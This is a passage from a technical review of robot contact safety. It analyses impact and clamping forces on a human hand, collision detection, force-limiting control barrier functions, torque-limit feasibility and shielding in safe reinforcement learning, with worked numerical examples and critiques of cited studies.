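The impact speed $v_0$ does not appear in $t_{\text{peak}}$, so slowing the robot down lowers the peak force but does not delay it. When the 4 kg arm from the earlier examples hits a free 0.6 kg hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the reduced mass is 0.52 kg and the force peaks after about 4 ms. If the hand is clamped, the reduced mass is the full 4 kg and the force peaks after about 11.5 ms.

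A controller reads its sensors at fixed intervals. In the worst case, the robot touches the hand just after a reading, and the controller detects the contact one full period later. The table shows how far the impact has progressed by then.

| Control period | Free hand | Clamped hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 37% of peak force | 14% of peak force |
| 6 ms | peak has passed | 73% of peak force |
| 33 ms | contact is over | impact is over, but the motors may still be pushing |

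Even at 1 ms, the motors can do little to reduce the peak force. Suppose the arm arrives at 0.5 m/s, and the controller recognises the contact at its first reading and immediately pulls back with 50 N. The peak on a free hand falls from 99 to 95 N. On a clamped hand it falls further, from 274 to 235 N, but remains far above 140 N. Real robots need extra time to tell a collision from sensor noise and to build up torque.

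### What collision detection achieves in tests

Experiments broadly agree with this calculation. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008) did not test collision reactions for the head because detecting a collision and reacting to it generally cannot reduce the impact force there. They report a benefit for the neck, perhaps because softer tissue gives the robot more time to react. *Safe & Accurate at Speed with Tendons* (2023) measures collisions of a lightweight arm and finds that inertia mainly determines the peak force, though the arm's compliant actuators also help reduce it.

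The most extensive evidence comes from *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, in which Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) measured 2,250 collisions with three robots. They covered the robots with air-filled pads that detect contact through a rise in pressure and can then stop the robot. By disconnecting the sensor in some tests, so that the pads only cushioned the impact, they could separate the effect of softness from the effect of detection.

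The free-contact tests used a measuring device mounted on a 5.3 kg sliding carriage. Padding alone reduced the peak force of a UR10e arm by 40%, and padding that also detected contact and stopped the robot reduced it by 39%. On a KUKA iiwa, the reductions were 46% and 45%. Detection therefore did not measurably reduce the peak force beyond what padding achieved. It is still useful in free contact, because a robot that does not stop may go on to trap the person.

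When Svarny and colleagues fixed the device to a table to imitate clamping, the peak force depended heavily on how the robot stopped. On the UR10e with its least restrictive safety settings, padding alone lowered the peak by 6% on average, padding that triggered an ordinary protective stop lowered it by 10%, and padding that triggered an emergency stop lowered it by 56%. The robot reacted about equally fast with either stop, so they attribute the difference to how it braked. They also calculated the robot's mass from the measured impulse and got up to 60 kg, while the mechanical model gave 12.5 kg. Motors that keep pushing during the impact would explain the discrepancy, and an emergency stop would then help by ending the push.

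Stopping the robot does not necessarily release the person, though. The UR10e generally bounced back after an ordinary stop, but the KUKA robots stayed where they were, and the iiwa's sustained force exceeded 140 N even with padding. *SafePR* (2025) studied a parallel robot, in which several arms together move one platform. It found that collisions ended within 50 to 75 ms, but that releasing a clamped object took longer the higher the force had become.

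In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024) measured the delay of a complete system. Their UR10e stops after a contact only if the standard's formula, applied to the robot's speed and effective mass, gives a force above the limit. At 0.6 m/s, the median time from detection to standstill was 0.22 s, whereas video showed that contact with a hanging 5.6 kg bucket lasted only 20 to 40 ms. The half second allowed for transient contact only determines when the lower force limit takes over, yet they consider the delay safe because it is shorter than that. If the estimate is above 280 N, the impact has already happened by the time the robot stops. As they note, the same estimate would be more useful before contact, because the robot could then slow down.

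In clamping tests at 0.4 m/s, their device recorded an average of 98 N, with a standard deviation of 44 N. They had put foam on the device to keep the robot's own safety system from interrupting the test, and they estimate the force would average 117 ± 53 N without it. Both averages are below the 140 N limit they apply, but with a spread that wide, perhaps a third of impacts without foam would exceed the limit.

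In *Unfreezing Social Navigation* (2022), a mobile robot's controller used force feedback to hold the mean contact force at about 52 N for speeds up to 1 m/s. But the first peak exceeded 150 N in most cases, which the study attributes to the control system's delay, and the robot took about a second to settle. The study concludes that something passively soft has to absorb part of the impact.

Feedback therefore suits sustained pressing. If an arm moves into a trapped hand at 1 cm/s, the force rises by 750 N per second and reaches 140 N after 0.19 s. A controller with a 1 ms period gets about 190 readings in that time, and one with a 33 ms period gets five. *Requirements for safe robots* (2009) warns that slow clamping can seriously threaten a person even when the robot has low inertia. For a fast impact, speed or energy has to be limited before contact.

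A soft cover raises that speed limit because it absorbs some of the collision energy. Svarny and colleagues add this energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}k_s d_s^2$, to the standard's formula, where $k_s$ is the cover's stiffness and $d_s$ is the distance it can compress. With a cover that has a stiffness of 3 N/mm and can compress by 16 mm, the permissible speed of a UR10e against a clamped hand rises from 0.26 to 0.35 m/s under the 280 N limit, and from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s under the 140 N limit.

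### How torque acts on force

In soft contact, the force depends on how far the robot has compressed the tissue. Torque affects this compression only through speed, so a basic barrier on the force fails, just as one on distance does. Such a constraint has relative degree two, meaning that torque first appears in the second derivative of the force.

One solution is to apply the barrier idea twice. For a mass $m$ pressing at speed $v$ against a clamped hand, start with $h = F_{\max} - F$. Since $\dot{F} = Kv$, requiring $\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$ gives

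$$v \le \frac{\alpha\,(F_{\max} - F)}{K}.$$

This is a speed limit that shrinks to zero as the force approaches its maximum. Torque acts directly on speed, so a second barrier can enforce this limit.

The condition must already hold at first touch, where $F = 0$, so a barrier on force still needs a speed limit before contact. With $F_{\max} = 140$ N and $\alpha = 10$ per second, the arm can be moving at no more than 0.019 m/s when it touches the hand. With $\alpha = 100$ per second, the limit rises to 0.19 m/s, but a 4 kg arm then has to brake with 75 N from the moment of contact, and the controller has to react well within 10 ms.

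In rigid contact, neither body yields, and the force depends on the torque at the same instant. For an arm at rest against a rigid surface without friction,

$$F = m_n\, n^\top J\, M^{-1}(\tau - g),$$

where $\tau$ lists the joint torques, $g$ lists the torques that balance gravity, and $m_n$ is the reflected mass. The force is linear in the torque, so a designer can write $F \le F_{\max}$ straight into the quadratic program and needs no barrier. For the sliding mass, the contact force simply equals the motor's push.

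Once everything has come to rest, a motor that pushes steadily with 140 N presses on a hand with 140 N, however soft the tissue is. Before then, the force can go higher. If the mass starts from rest at the surface, the motor suddenly applies 140 N, and the tissue behaves like an undamped spring, the force peaks at 280 N. Real tissue dissipates some energy, so the actual peak would lie somewhere between 140 N and 280 N.

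### A barrier for every force and torque

*Barrier functions enable safety-conscious force-feedback control* (Dawson, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) avoids the second derivative by commanding speed instead of torque. A wrist sensor on the two-armed TIAGo robot measures force along three axes and torque about three axes. The user sets a limit for each of the six quantities, and each limit has its own barrier. The controller is otherwise designed to hold a target pose. Because the barriers are separate, a limit of 25 N on each force axis allows a diagonal push of up to 43 N.

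For a force $F$ along one axis, their barrier (with the sign reversed to match the convention used so far) is

$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_{\max}^2 - F^2\right).$$

They model the contact as a spring of unknown stiffness $k$, and assume that motion along one axis does not affect the force along another. If the robot moves into the contact at speed $v$, then $\dot{F} = kv$, and the barrier condition becomes

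$$k\,F v \le \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(F_{\max}^2 - F^2\right).$$

The controller doesn't know $k$, so it enforces

$$F v \le \frac{a}{2}\left(F_{\max}^2 - F^2\right)$$

with a gain $a$ that the designer chooses. This is the original condition with $\alpha = ka$. Whatever the stiffness, $\alpha$ is positive as long as $k$ and $a$ are, and any positive $\alpha$ keeps the system in the safe set. The stiffness changes only how quickly the force may approach its limit. That is the whole proof, and it is correct for a controller that acts continuously.

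Dawson and colleagues set the force limit to 25 N and tested the controller by hanging a bag from the gripper. The arm held its position with 20 N in the bag and, as intended, lowered the bag when they added another 5 N. But lowering a hanging bag doesn't reduce its pull, so the force fell only when the bag reached the floor. The theorem assumes that yielding reduces the force, as it does with a spring, which was not true in this test. The test showed that the controller reacts sensibly to an overload, but not that it bounds the force.

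Dawson and colleagues then had the robot and a person carry a panel of foam insulation together, with force limits of 10 N per axis after allowing for half the panel's weight. The robot followed as the person pushed, pulled and twisted the panel. The arm was away from its target pose for most of the task, which suggests that the barriers were active. Some testers found the robot sluggish, which they attribute to its 30 Hz force sensor and restricted speed.

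The proof does not strictly cover this task either, because it assumes a spring with a fixed resting position, and a person's hands move. If a stiff hand moves towards the robot at 0.1 m/s, the force rises by 250 N in one thirtieth of a second, even if the robot stands still.

### The theorem at 30 updates per second

Dawson and colleagues recommend a gain of 1 as a sensible default and write that the gains do not affect safety. The safety claim is true in continuous time, but their robot updates its command 30 times a second and holds it constant between updates.

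Suppose the limit is 25 N, the sensor reads 20 N, and the contact is as stiff as a clamped hand, at 75 N/mm. With $a = 1$, the condition allows a speed of

$$v \le \frac{25^2 - 20^2}{2 \times 20} \approx 5.6 \text{ m/s}$$

into the contact. But only 5 N remain before the limit, which the robot uses up by moving 0.067 mm. To stay within the limit until the next update, it may move at no more than 0.002 m/s. The condition allows a speed about 2,800 times too high.

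The robot would never move at 5.6 m/s, because its command also depends on the pull towards the target pose. With the settings from the load test, their optimisation in one dimension gives a speed of 5 cm/s when the target lies 10 cm beyond the surface. The barrier doesn't change this speed, and one update later the force has risen by 125 N, to 145 N. The condition then requires the arm to retreat at 70 m/s.

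The cause is the relation $\alpha = ka$. At a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, a gain of 1 makes $\alpha$ 75,000 per second. The force may then approach its limit on a time scale of about 13 microseconds, while the controller acts only every 33 ms. The experiments did not expose this problem because the hanging bag and the hand-held foam panel gave way much more easily than such a stiff contact would.

Part of the repair is to tie the gain to the stiffest contact the robot could meet, $k_{\max}$, and to the control period $T$. But reducing the gain in the squared barrier is not enough. At $F = 0$, its left-hand side is zero, so it allows any speed at all. With the gain reduced to $1/(k_{\max}T)$, or 0.0004, a robot that measures 1 N may still move at 0.12 m/s, which would add over 300 N in one step. The simpler barrier $h = F_{\max} - F$ avoids this and leads to

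$$v \le \frac{F_{\max} - F}{k_{\max}\,T}.$$

For the example, it gives speeds of 0.002 m/s at 20 N and 0.01 m/s at first touch. With a 1 ms period, these rise to 0.067 and 0.33 m/s. The designer no longer needs the exact stiffness but still needs an upper bound on it, so the theorem keeps only part of its main advantage.

A soft cover also helps here because it lowers the combined stiffness. A 3 N/mm pad in front of a 75 N/mm hand gives a combined stiffness of about 2.9 N/mm, so at 30 Hz the robot could move at about 0.05 m/s with 5 N remaining. The pad reaches its full 16 mm of compression at 48 N, above the 25 N limit.

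Cabral Muchacho, Laha and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Complementarity Constraints and Control Barrier Functions for Safe Whole-Body Robot Control*, arrive at the same gain by starting from complementarity constraints. A complementarity constraint requires two quantities to be non-negative and at least one to be zero. In contact mechanics, these are the gap between two bodies and the force between them. In obstacle avoidance, they are the remaining clearance and the correction to the robot's velocity, so the controller corrects the velocity only when the clearance would otherwise become too small.

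They predict the clearance one step ahead and require $h + T\dot{h} \ge \delta$, where $\delta$ is a safety margin. Rearranged, this is

$$\dot{h} \ge -\frac{1}{T}\,(h - \delta),$$

which is a barrier condition with $\alpha = 1/T$. They prove that the two methods then give the same command for robots controlled by velocity. The margin makes up for what happens between updates, and the designer calculates it from Lipschitz constants, which bound how quickly a function can change.

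In their own work, $h$ is the distance to an obstacle, so the method prevents contact but does not limit its force. If $h$ is $F_{\max} - F$ instead, the same algebra gives the repaired speed limit, with $\delta$ as a reserve in newtons. For an ideal spring and a robot that follows its speed command exactly, the force changes linearly during each step and $\delta$ can be zero. Tissue that stiffens as it compresses, a delayed sensor or a moving hand would each require a larger reserve.

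### Limiting penetration

A controller can also limit the force without a force sensor if it knows where the surface is and how stiff it is. *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (Dickson, Pacheco Garcia and colleagues, 2025) does this for an arm made of soft, air-driven segments. A soft arm can press too hard if it is driven far enough, even though such robots are often assumed to be safe because they give way.

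They convert the force limit into a maximum penetration, which for a spring is $F_{\max}/K$, and shift the known surface outwards by that distance. The tip of the arm may go anywhere inside the shifted boundary. The command acts on the tip's acceleration, so they use a barrier that depends on both distance and speed. A quadratic program corrects the air pressures.

On the real robot, with a flexible plastic sheet as the surface, the uncorrected motion exceeded the force limit by 21%. With the two less cautious barrier settings, the arm touched the sheet, and the force peaked at 83% and 91% of the limit. With the most cautious setting, the arm never touched the sheet. Very large gains pushed the force over the limit in both simulation and hardware, which Dickson and colleagues attribute mainly to the time between updates.

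This method bounds the force, but under demanding assumptions. The limit was only about 0.22 N, the surface was very soft, and the commanded motion took a minute per cycle, so impacts hardly mattered. For a clamped hand, the force reaches 140 N at 1.9 mm of penetration, and a 1 mm error in the hand's position would change the force by 75 N. The barrier also covers only the tip, and in some tests another part of the arm touched the sheet while the tip stayed within its limit.

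### Softening the contact

Engineers often handle contact with impedance control, which makes the robot behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target position. At rest, the contact force equals the virtual spring's stiffness times the distance to the target. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and a target 5 cm inside a person's arm, the robot presses with 50 N. If the target is 20 cm away instead, the robot presses with 200 N. This force is bounded only if something else limits the distance, and that bound does not cover the force of the impact.

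Choosing the virtual stiffness is also a compromise. When Dawson and colleagues tried such a controller in their load test, the highest stable stiffness was 40 N/m. At that stiffness, the controller could not support the 20 N bag, which would stretch the virtual spring by half a metre. Their barrier controller could hold the bag firmly and yield only near the limit.

A variable-impedance controller changes the stiffness while the robot moves. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (Barjini, Bahari and Mattila, 2026) simulates one for a large industrial arm near a wall and a ceiling. As the measured force rises or the arm approaches either surface, the virtual stiffness falls from 20,000 to 3,000 N/m and the damping increases. A separate barrier filter keeps the arm 5 cm away from both surfaces and its actuators within their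 range of travel.

Without either addition, the contact force peaked at 20.8 kN. Variable impedance reduced the peak to 1.5 kN but set no upper bound on the force. That peak is still more than ten times the quasi-static limit for a hand, although the arm is meant for work such as mining, not for touching people. With the barriers, the force was zero because the arm never reached the wall or ceiling.

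A force barrier could benefit from the way Barjini and colleagues handle the arm's errors in following speed commands. They measured the largest error, added 20%, and tightened every barrier condition by that amount. In the example with the clamped hand at 30 Hz, this margin would be severe. If the condition allows 2 mm/s and the arm's speed can be wrong by 5 mm/s, the controller has to command a retreat at 3 mm/s to be sure of staying below 25 N.

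## Can motor torque limits and safety limits be guaranteed together?

A safety filter can require more torque than the motors can produce. For example, the force barrier's faster setting required a 4 kg arm to brake with 75 N from the moment it touched a hand. If the motors can brake with only 20 N, the proof behind the barrier no longer applies. Torque and safety limits can be guaranteed together only while the arm can still stop in time and nobody pushes it harder than its motors can resist.

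### Why clipping after the filter fails

A torque limit alone is easy to enforce. If a controller commands 25 N·m from a motor limited to 18 N·m, the software sends 18 N·m instead, which is called clipping or saturation. Clipping after a safety filter causes problems because the filter's torques satisfy the barrier condition together, and changing one of them can violate it.

Take an arm with two joints that is moving towards a person. Suppose the barrier condition at one instant is

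$$2\tau_1 + \tau_2 \ge 50,$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are braking torques in N·m. Joint 1 counts double because each newton-metre there slows the gripper twice as much. If the controller wanted no braking at all, a filter that ignores the motor limits picks the nearest command that satisfies the condition, which is 20 N·m for joint 1 and 10 N·m for joint 2. With motors limited to 18 N·m each, clipping reduces the first torque to 18 N·m. The left-hand side drops to 46 and the condition fails. But a safe command was available, namely 18 and 14 N·m. The filter would have found it if the quadratic program had included the motor limits.

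Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact test of whether such a command exists. They write the barrier condition as $a^\top u \ge b$. Each motor contributes most at one end of its range, so the largest value the left-hand side can reach is

$$M = \sum_i \max\{a_i u_{\min,i},\; a_i u_{\max,i}\}.$$

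The program has a solution if and only if $M \ge b$. Here $M$ is 54, so there is a solution for $b = 50$ but not for $b = 60$. If the desired command respects the motor limits, the algorithm first computes the correction without those limits, then holds any motor that has reached its limit there and shares the remaining correction among the others. In the example, it holds joint 1 at 18 N·m and raises joint 2 from 10 to 14 N·m. The method also handles limits on how quickly a motor's command may change, which narrow the range available at each step.

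Clipping the desired command before solving the full program does not reduce safety, but the result may be farther from the original command than necessary. According to *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026), clipping gives the exact answer if the barriers and the motor limits act along the same directions and those directions are perpendicular in a suitable sense. A robot's joints usually affect the gripper's motion together, so a designer cannot count on these conditions being met.

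A solver may also fail to find a solution that exists. Autenrieb and colleagues tested 1,920 solvable problems, and a standard interior-point solver failed on seven of them, all close to the limit of what the actuators could achieve. Their own algorithm solved every one. They tested the complete filter on a simulated aircraft, not a robot arm. They also caution that a solution at one instant does not guarantee one later.

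### When no permitted torque is safe

Suppose a hand may be trapped 0.05 m ahead of the 4 kg arm, which is approaching at 0.8 m/s. The motors can brake it at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}} = \frac{0.8^2}{2 \times 5} = 0.064 \text{ m}.$$

The arm is not touching anyone and its torques are within their limits, so it has not violated any limit yet. But stopping before it reaches the hand, 0.05 m away, would take a deceleration of 6.4 m/s², which is more than the motors can provide. Even under full braking, the arm reaches the hand at about 0.37 m/s, and the spring formula gives a peak force of about 205 N, above the quasi-static limit of 140 N. The arm is also moving too fast to keep the contact force within that limit. It would have to arrive at no more than 0.26 m/s, the speed that corresponds to 140 N, which means moving at no more than 0.75 m/s now. Less than 20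 ms ago, when the arm was 0.064 m from the hand, it could still have stopped in time.

A state is viable if some sequence of permitted torques keeps the robot within every limit forever. A state is feasible but not viable if the robot is within every limit now but no such sequence exists, as with the arm in the example. A filter that checks only the next millisecond would not detect this, because the impact is still 85 ms away even with full braking. For motion along a line, the viable states are those in which the stopping distance is no longer than the distance to the hand.

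Kim (2026) argues in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that many safety claims are made without this check. They rely on a "candidate" barrier function, such as the distance to a hand, without showing that at every state in the claimed safe set, some permitted command satisfies the barrier condition. At states where no permitted command does, the quadratic program has no solution and the controller is undefined.

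For the arm on a line, the designer can do this check by hand. Applying the barrier idea twice to the distance gives a speed limit of $v \le \alpha d$. An arm moving exactly at this limit decelerates at $\alpha v$, so the motors can brake hard enough only if $\alpha v \le a_{\max}$. With a speed of 0.8 m/s and a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², $\alpha$ can be at most 6.25 per second. At that value, the arm has to start braking 0.128 m from the hand, which is twice its shortest stopping distance.

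Kim simulated a disc-shaped robot with a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² among ten obstacles, with 100 runs for each setting. With barrier gains of 1 or 2, the robot never collided at any speed limit from 1 to 5 m/s. With a gain of 5, it collided in 50% to 82% of runs, although the optimization problem was unsolvable in at most 7%. So a badly tuned filter can fail even when its solver finds a solution. A simpler rule, which only required the predicted position two steps ahead to be clear of obstacles, led to collisions in 87% to 93% of runs.

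The same rule caused no collisions on an arm modelled as following speed commands instantly. A zero-speed command always stops such an arm, so Kim considers successful tests on this kind of model weak evidence about robots with inertia.

### What a slack variable does

To make sure the program always has a solution, engineers often add a slack variable $\delta$, which measures how far the command may fall short of the barrier condition:

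$$\min_{u,\,\delta \ge 0}\; \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 + \rho\,\delta^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x) - \delta, \quad u_{\min} \le u \le u_{\max}.$$

A large enough $\delta$ satisfies the condition whatever the robot does, so only the weight $\rho$ discourages violations. The arm that needs to brake at 6.4 m/s² can manage only 5. If the controller's preferred command is no braking, the optimal solution with $\rho = 1$ is to brake at 3.2 m/s², which leaves a shortfall of 3.2 even though the motors could brake harder. With $\rho = 100$, the arm brakes at the full 5 m/s² and still hits the hand.

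The hard constraint has become a penalty, so how strongly the arm brakes depends on a weight the designer chose. Kim calls systems that treat safety as a penalty "safety-informed" at best.

A squared penalty gives up some safety even when the limits are compatible. If the arm needs to brake at 4 m/s² and is able to, a weight of 10 makes it brake at only 3.6 m/s². A penalty proportional to $\delta$ avoids this. The first term of the objective is the square of the deceleration, which rises by at most 10 per extra m/s² in the range up to 5 m/s². With any weight above 10, braking harder therefore always adds less to the objective than using slack, so $\delta$ stays at zero and the hard constraint holds whenever the motors can meet it. This is called an exact penalty. It still cannot make the arm stop in 0.05 m.

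The designer could put the slack on the torque limits instead. The program would then command braking at 6.4 m/s², but motors that can manage only 5 m/s² would still brake at 5 m/s². This option helps only if the stated torque limit is set below the motors' real maximum, for instance to prevent wear.

### Ranking the limits

If the limits conflict, the designer can at least decide which to relax first. In *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) solve a series of quadratic programs in order of priority. Each program is restricted to commands that preserve what the earlier ones achieved. Two of the team, Califano and Roozing, also worked on the energy barrier described earlier.

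Their example is a seven-joint arm that a person holds by a handle, as in rehabilitation. Limits on joint position, speed and torque are strict, as is collision avoidance, and none of them has slack. Within these limits, the controller pursues three goals in this order:

1. Keep the handle's response to the person as the original controller intended.
2. Keep the arm's kinetic energy below a cap, with as little slack as possible.
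3. Keep the arm's remaining motion close to the original command.

The arm can swing its elbow without moving the handle, so the controller can reduce energy without changing how the handle feels. If that isn't enough, the controller raises the energy cap by the smallest slack that makes the second program solvable, and the third program must stay within the new cap.

Luo and colleagues tested this on a Franka Emika Panda whose controller imitated a spring with a stiffness of 200 N/m. They abruptly moved the spring's resting position by 0.2 m, which stored 4 J in it. A single program kept the kinetic energy below the cap but changed the force at the handle. The ranked version left that force unchanged, moved the elbow more, and raised the energy cap when necessary.

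They then applied a virtual push of 25 N that alternated between opposite directions. The energy again exceeded its original cap when the handle's behaviour was ranked first. Ranking the energy cap first kept the energy within the cap, but the handle behaved less as intended.

They argue that a temporary excess of energy may be tolerable, and that the right cap is uncertain because it depends on the person and the contact. That may be reasonable for someone holding the handle, but the energy of a moving arm also determines how hard it hits a trapped hand. If the designer sets the cap at 0.13 J to keep the force on a clamped hand below 140 N, and the slack doubles the allowed energy, the force can reach about 198 N. The program doesn't bound the slack, so an energy cap ranked below performance doesn't guarantee any force limit.

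If the strict limits conflict, no command satisfies them all, and the method offers no fallback. Luo and colleagues suggest guiding the human operator away from such situations, for instance through a virtual-reality headset, so the guarantee on the strict limits depends partly on the operator following the guidance. Their experiments tested the choice between energy and performance but did not test a conflict among the strict limits.

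### Keeping the arm able to stop

It would be better to avoid states in which the limits conflict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control*, try to do this by computing torque bounds that keep the arm viable. They count a state as viable only if braking every joint as hard as possible brings the arm to rest without a collision. This test is cautious because it rejects some viable states, such as those in which the arm could avoid a collision only by swerving.

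The way they apply the test depends on the danger:

- For joint positions and speeds, formulas based on stopping distance give the permitted accelerations.
- For collisions of the arm with itself, they simulated braking from three million states and trained a neural network to recognise the safe ones.
- For outside obstacles, they compute the smallest distance between arm and obstacle along the braking path.

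Near the edge of the safe set, the controller requires that the network's score or the smallest distance not decrease in the next step. It uses the robot's dynamics to convert these requirements into torque bounds, which enter the same quadratic program as the motor limits.

When the team pushed a real Panda arm towards a ball, the arm resisted and stopped before touching the ball. It also moved away from an approaching ball. An operator used the arm to press the switch of a desk lamp by giving only rough target positions. In simulations with all the constraints, the controller ran about 155 times a second. An earlier method based on barrier functions ran 66 times a second, even though it checked only the last three links of the arm for collisions with outside objects.

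The proof assumes an accurate model of the arm and a viable starting state, and the neural network is a further source of error. It classified 99.27% of test states correctly. Zhang and colleagues chose its threshold to recognise as many viable states as possible, and report that it recognised 99.74% of them. But accepting a state that isn't viable is the dangerous mistake. Since accuracy on viable states was above the overall 99.27%, accuracy on non-viable states must have been below it, so the network wrongly accepted more than 0.73% of the non-viable states.

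Another problem is that their definition of viability uses fixed limits on acceleration, while the acceleration a motor can produce depends on the load. At 0.7 m/s, the 4 kg arm needs 0.049 m to stop and would just avoid the hand. If someone pushes it forwards with 4 N, the push cancels a fifth of its 20 N braking force. The arm then needs 0.061 m to stop, so the state is no longer viable.

The constraint against hitting outside obstacles has slack, while the constraint against self-collision does not. If the controller treats a person as an outside obstacle and cannot satisfy both constraints, it relaxes the one protecting the person. The arm also becomes stiff and may stop being passive when it enforces a constraint, so it may yield less to someone pushing it.

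The guarantee does not hold outside the viable set. Zhang and colleagues write that the optimisation brings the arm back into the set, but their formula applies the collision constraints only while the score or distance is slightly above zero. An arm that has already crossed the boundary would therefore no longer be subject to them.

### How hard may a person push?

A forward push uses up braking force that the arm may need to stop in time. The table shows the largest steady forward push the 4 kg arm can withstand when the hand is 0.05 m away and the motors can brake with 20 N.

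| Speed | Braking force needed without a push | Largest forward push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 3.6 N | 16.4 N |
| 0.5 m/s | 10 N | 10 N |
| 0.7 m/s | 19.6 N | 0.4 N |
| 0.8 m/s | 25.6 N | none |

Lawan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions*, define such a set of pushes for a whole arm. The safety limits in their case concern joint positions and speeds. For a state $x$, the set is

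$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \{F_h : \text{some } \ddot q \text{ satisfies } \ddot q_{\text{low}}(x) \le \ddot q \le \ddot q_{\text{high}}(x) \text{ and } \tau_{\min} \le \tau(x,\ddot q,F_h) \le \tau_{\max}\}.$$

Here $F_h$ is the force and torque that the person applies at the gripper, $\ddot q$ lists the joint accelerations, and $\tau(x,\ddot q,F_h)$ gives the motor torques needed to produce them despite the push. The lower and upper bounds on acceleration come from barrier functions. For a joint moving towards its upper limit, the barrier in their simulation is

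$$h = 1 - \left(\frac{q}{q_{\max}}\right)^6 - \frac{\dot q}{\dot q_{\max}}.$$

The function $h$ reduces the permitted speed to zero as the joint approaches its angle limit. A joint with limits of 126° and 17 revolutions per minute may turn at about 13 revolutions per minute at 100° and about 4 at 120°. Because $h$ depends on speed, torque affects $\dot h$ directly. A matching function covers the other direction, and the barrier takes the smaller of the two values. This can create a kink, which is why the barrier is called nonsmooth.

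Lawan and colleagues keep the joint limits hard and soften the torque limits with an exact penalty. They prove that the torques and joints stay within their limits as long as the person's push stays in $\mathcal{F}(x)$. The proof also requires a measurement of the push and known bounds on the model error that remains after the controller's online corrections.

To measure how close a push is to the edge of the set, the method computes the largest force the arm can withstand in each of six directions, forwards and backwards along three axes, and uses the smallest of the six as a warning threshold. This threshold can mislead for diagonal pushes. The set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two pushes in the set is also in it. If the arm can withstand 30 N in all six directions, convexity guarantees only about 17 N in the worst diagonal direction. A diagonal push of 25 N could therefore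 break the torque limits without crossing the 30 N threshold.

In simulation, the controller ran a seven-joint Kinova Gen3 arm using a model that left out friction and had physical parameters wrong by up to 50%. A nearly diagonal push on the gripper peaked at about 32 N. With torque limits of 32 N·m on the four joints nearest the base, the controller stayed within both the torque and safety limits. An ordinary impedance controller with the same faulty model broke both.

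They then lowered the torque limit on these joints to 15 N·m. The push repeatedly exceeded the threshold, and the controller went over the torque limits while the joints stayed within their position and speed limits.

The simulated motors could supply the extra torque. On a real robot with a physical maximum of 15 N·m, the motors would cap the commanded torque at that value, and the guarantee on the joint limits would fail too. So the behaviour outside the set is useful only if the torque limit is set below the motors' physical maximum.

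Staying inside the set does not guarantee a limit on the force on the person. When someone pushes on the gripper with 150 N, the gripper pushes back on the hand with 150 N. The arm may withstand this without exceeding its own limits, but the force on the hand is above the quasi-static limit of 140 N.

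## How does a shield check an action before the robot takes it?

A shield checks each proposed action against a model of the robot and its surroundings, and substitutes a safe action if the check fails. The check extends beyond the next instant, because a safety filter that checks only that instant can let an arm get into a state from which it can no longer stop in time. The shields for robot arms described below always keep in reserve a braking manoeuvre that they have already checked.

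### Rules for a water tank

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shielding to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), adopting the idea from a 2015 paper that proposed attaching a shield to a system to enforce safety rules while it runs. The designer writes the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "the tank never overflows", and supplies a coarse model of the environment. The model must include all behaviour that occurs in reality, though it may also include some that never does.

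One of their examples is a tank that holds 100 litres of hot water. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. A learner tries to save heating energy without letting the tank overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. If the learner opens the valve at 94 litres, 6 litres may flow in before it can close the valve, which would fill the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

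An algorithm finds such thresholds by treating the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows and the controller tries never to break a rule. The algorithm computes all the states from which the controller can always avoid breaking a rule, which correspond to the viable states of an arm. The shield permits every action that is certain to lead to another such state. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rules always hold if the model is correct, and that the shield interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation.

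The game for the tank has 602 states, but computing all the safe states in advance doesn't scale to an arm. Dividing the position and speed of each of six joints into just ten values each would give a trillion combinations, without counting the person. Shields for arms therefore check one proposed motion at a time.

### Masking, replacing and projecting

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 papers on methods with hard guarantees and sorts the methods by how they change an action. Suppose a policy can command any speed between −1 and 1 m/s along a line, the shield has verified speeds between −0.25 and 0.25 m/s as safe, and the policy selects 0.6 m/s.

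- **Masking** lets the policy choose only among verified actions. If the policy picks from a list of speeds, the shield deletes the unsafe ones. For continuous commands, Krasowski and colleagues propose shrinking the whole range, which turns 0.6 into 0.15 m/s. It also turns a safe command of 0.2 into 0.05 m/s.
- **Replacement** discards the 0.6 m/s and executes something else, either a random verified speed or the output of a failsafe controller, such as braking.
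- **Projection** picks the nearest verified speed, 0.25 m/s. A barrier filter's quadratic program does this.

Masking requires computing the whole set of safe actions before the policy chooses. A shield that replaces unsafe actions with a failsafe action only has to check the one action the policy proposes and have a fallback ready. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a failsafe controller is the only feasible form of replacement when the safe set would take too long to compute. Only three of the 47 papers concern robot arms, and none of those three uses masking. *X-Safe* (2026) has since applied masking to policies for robot arms.

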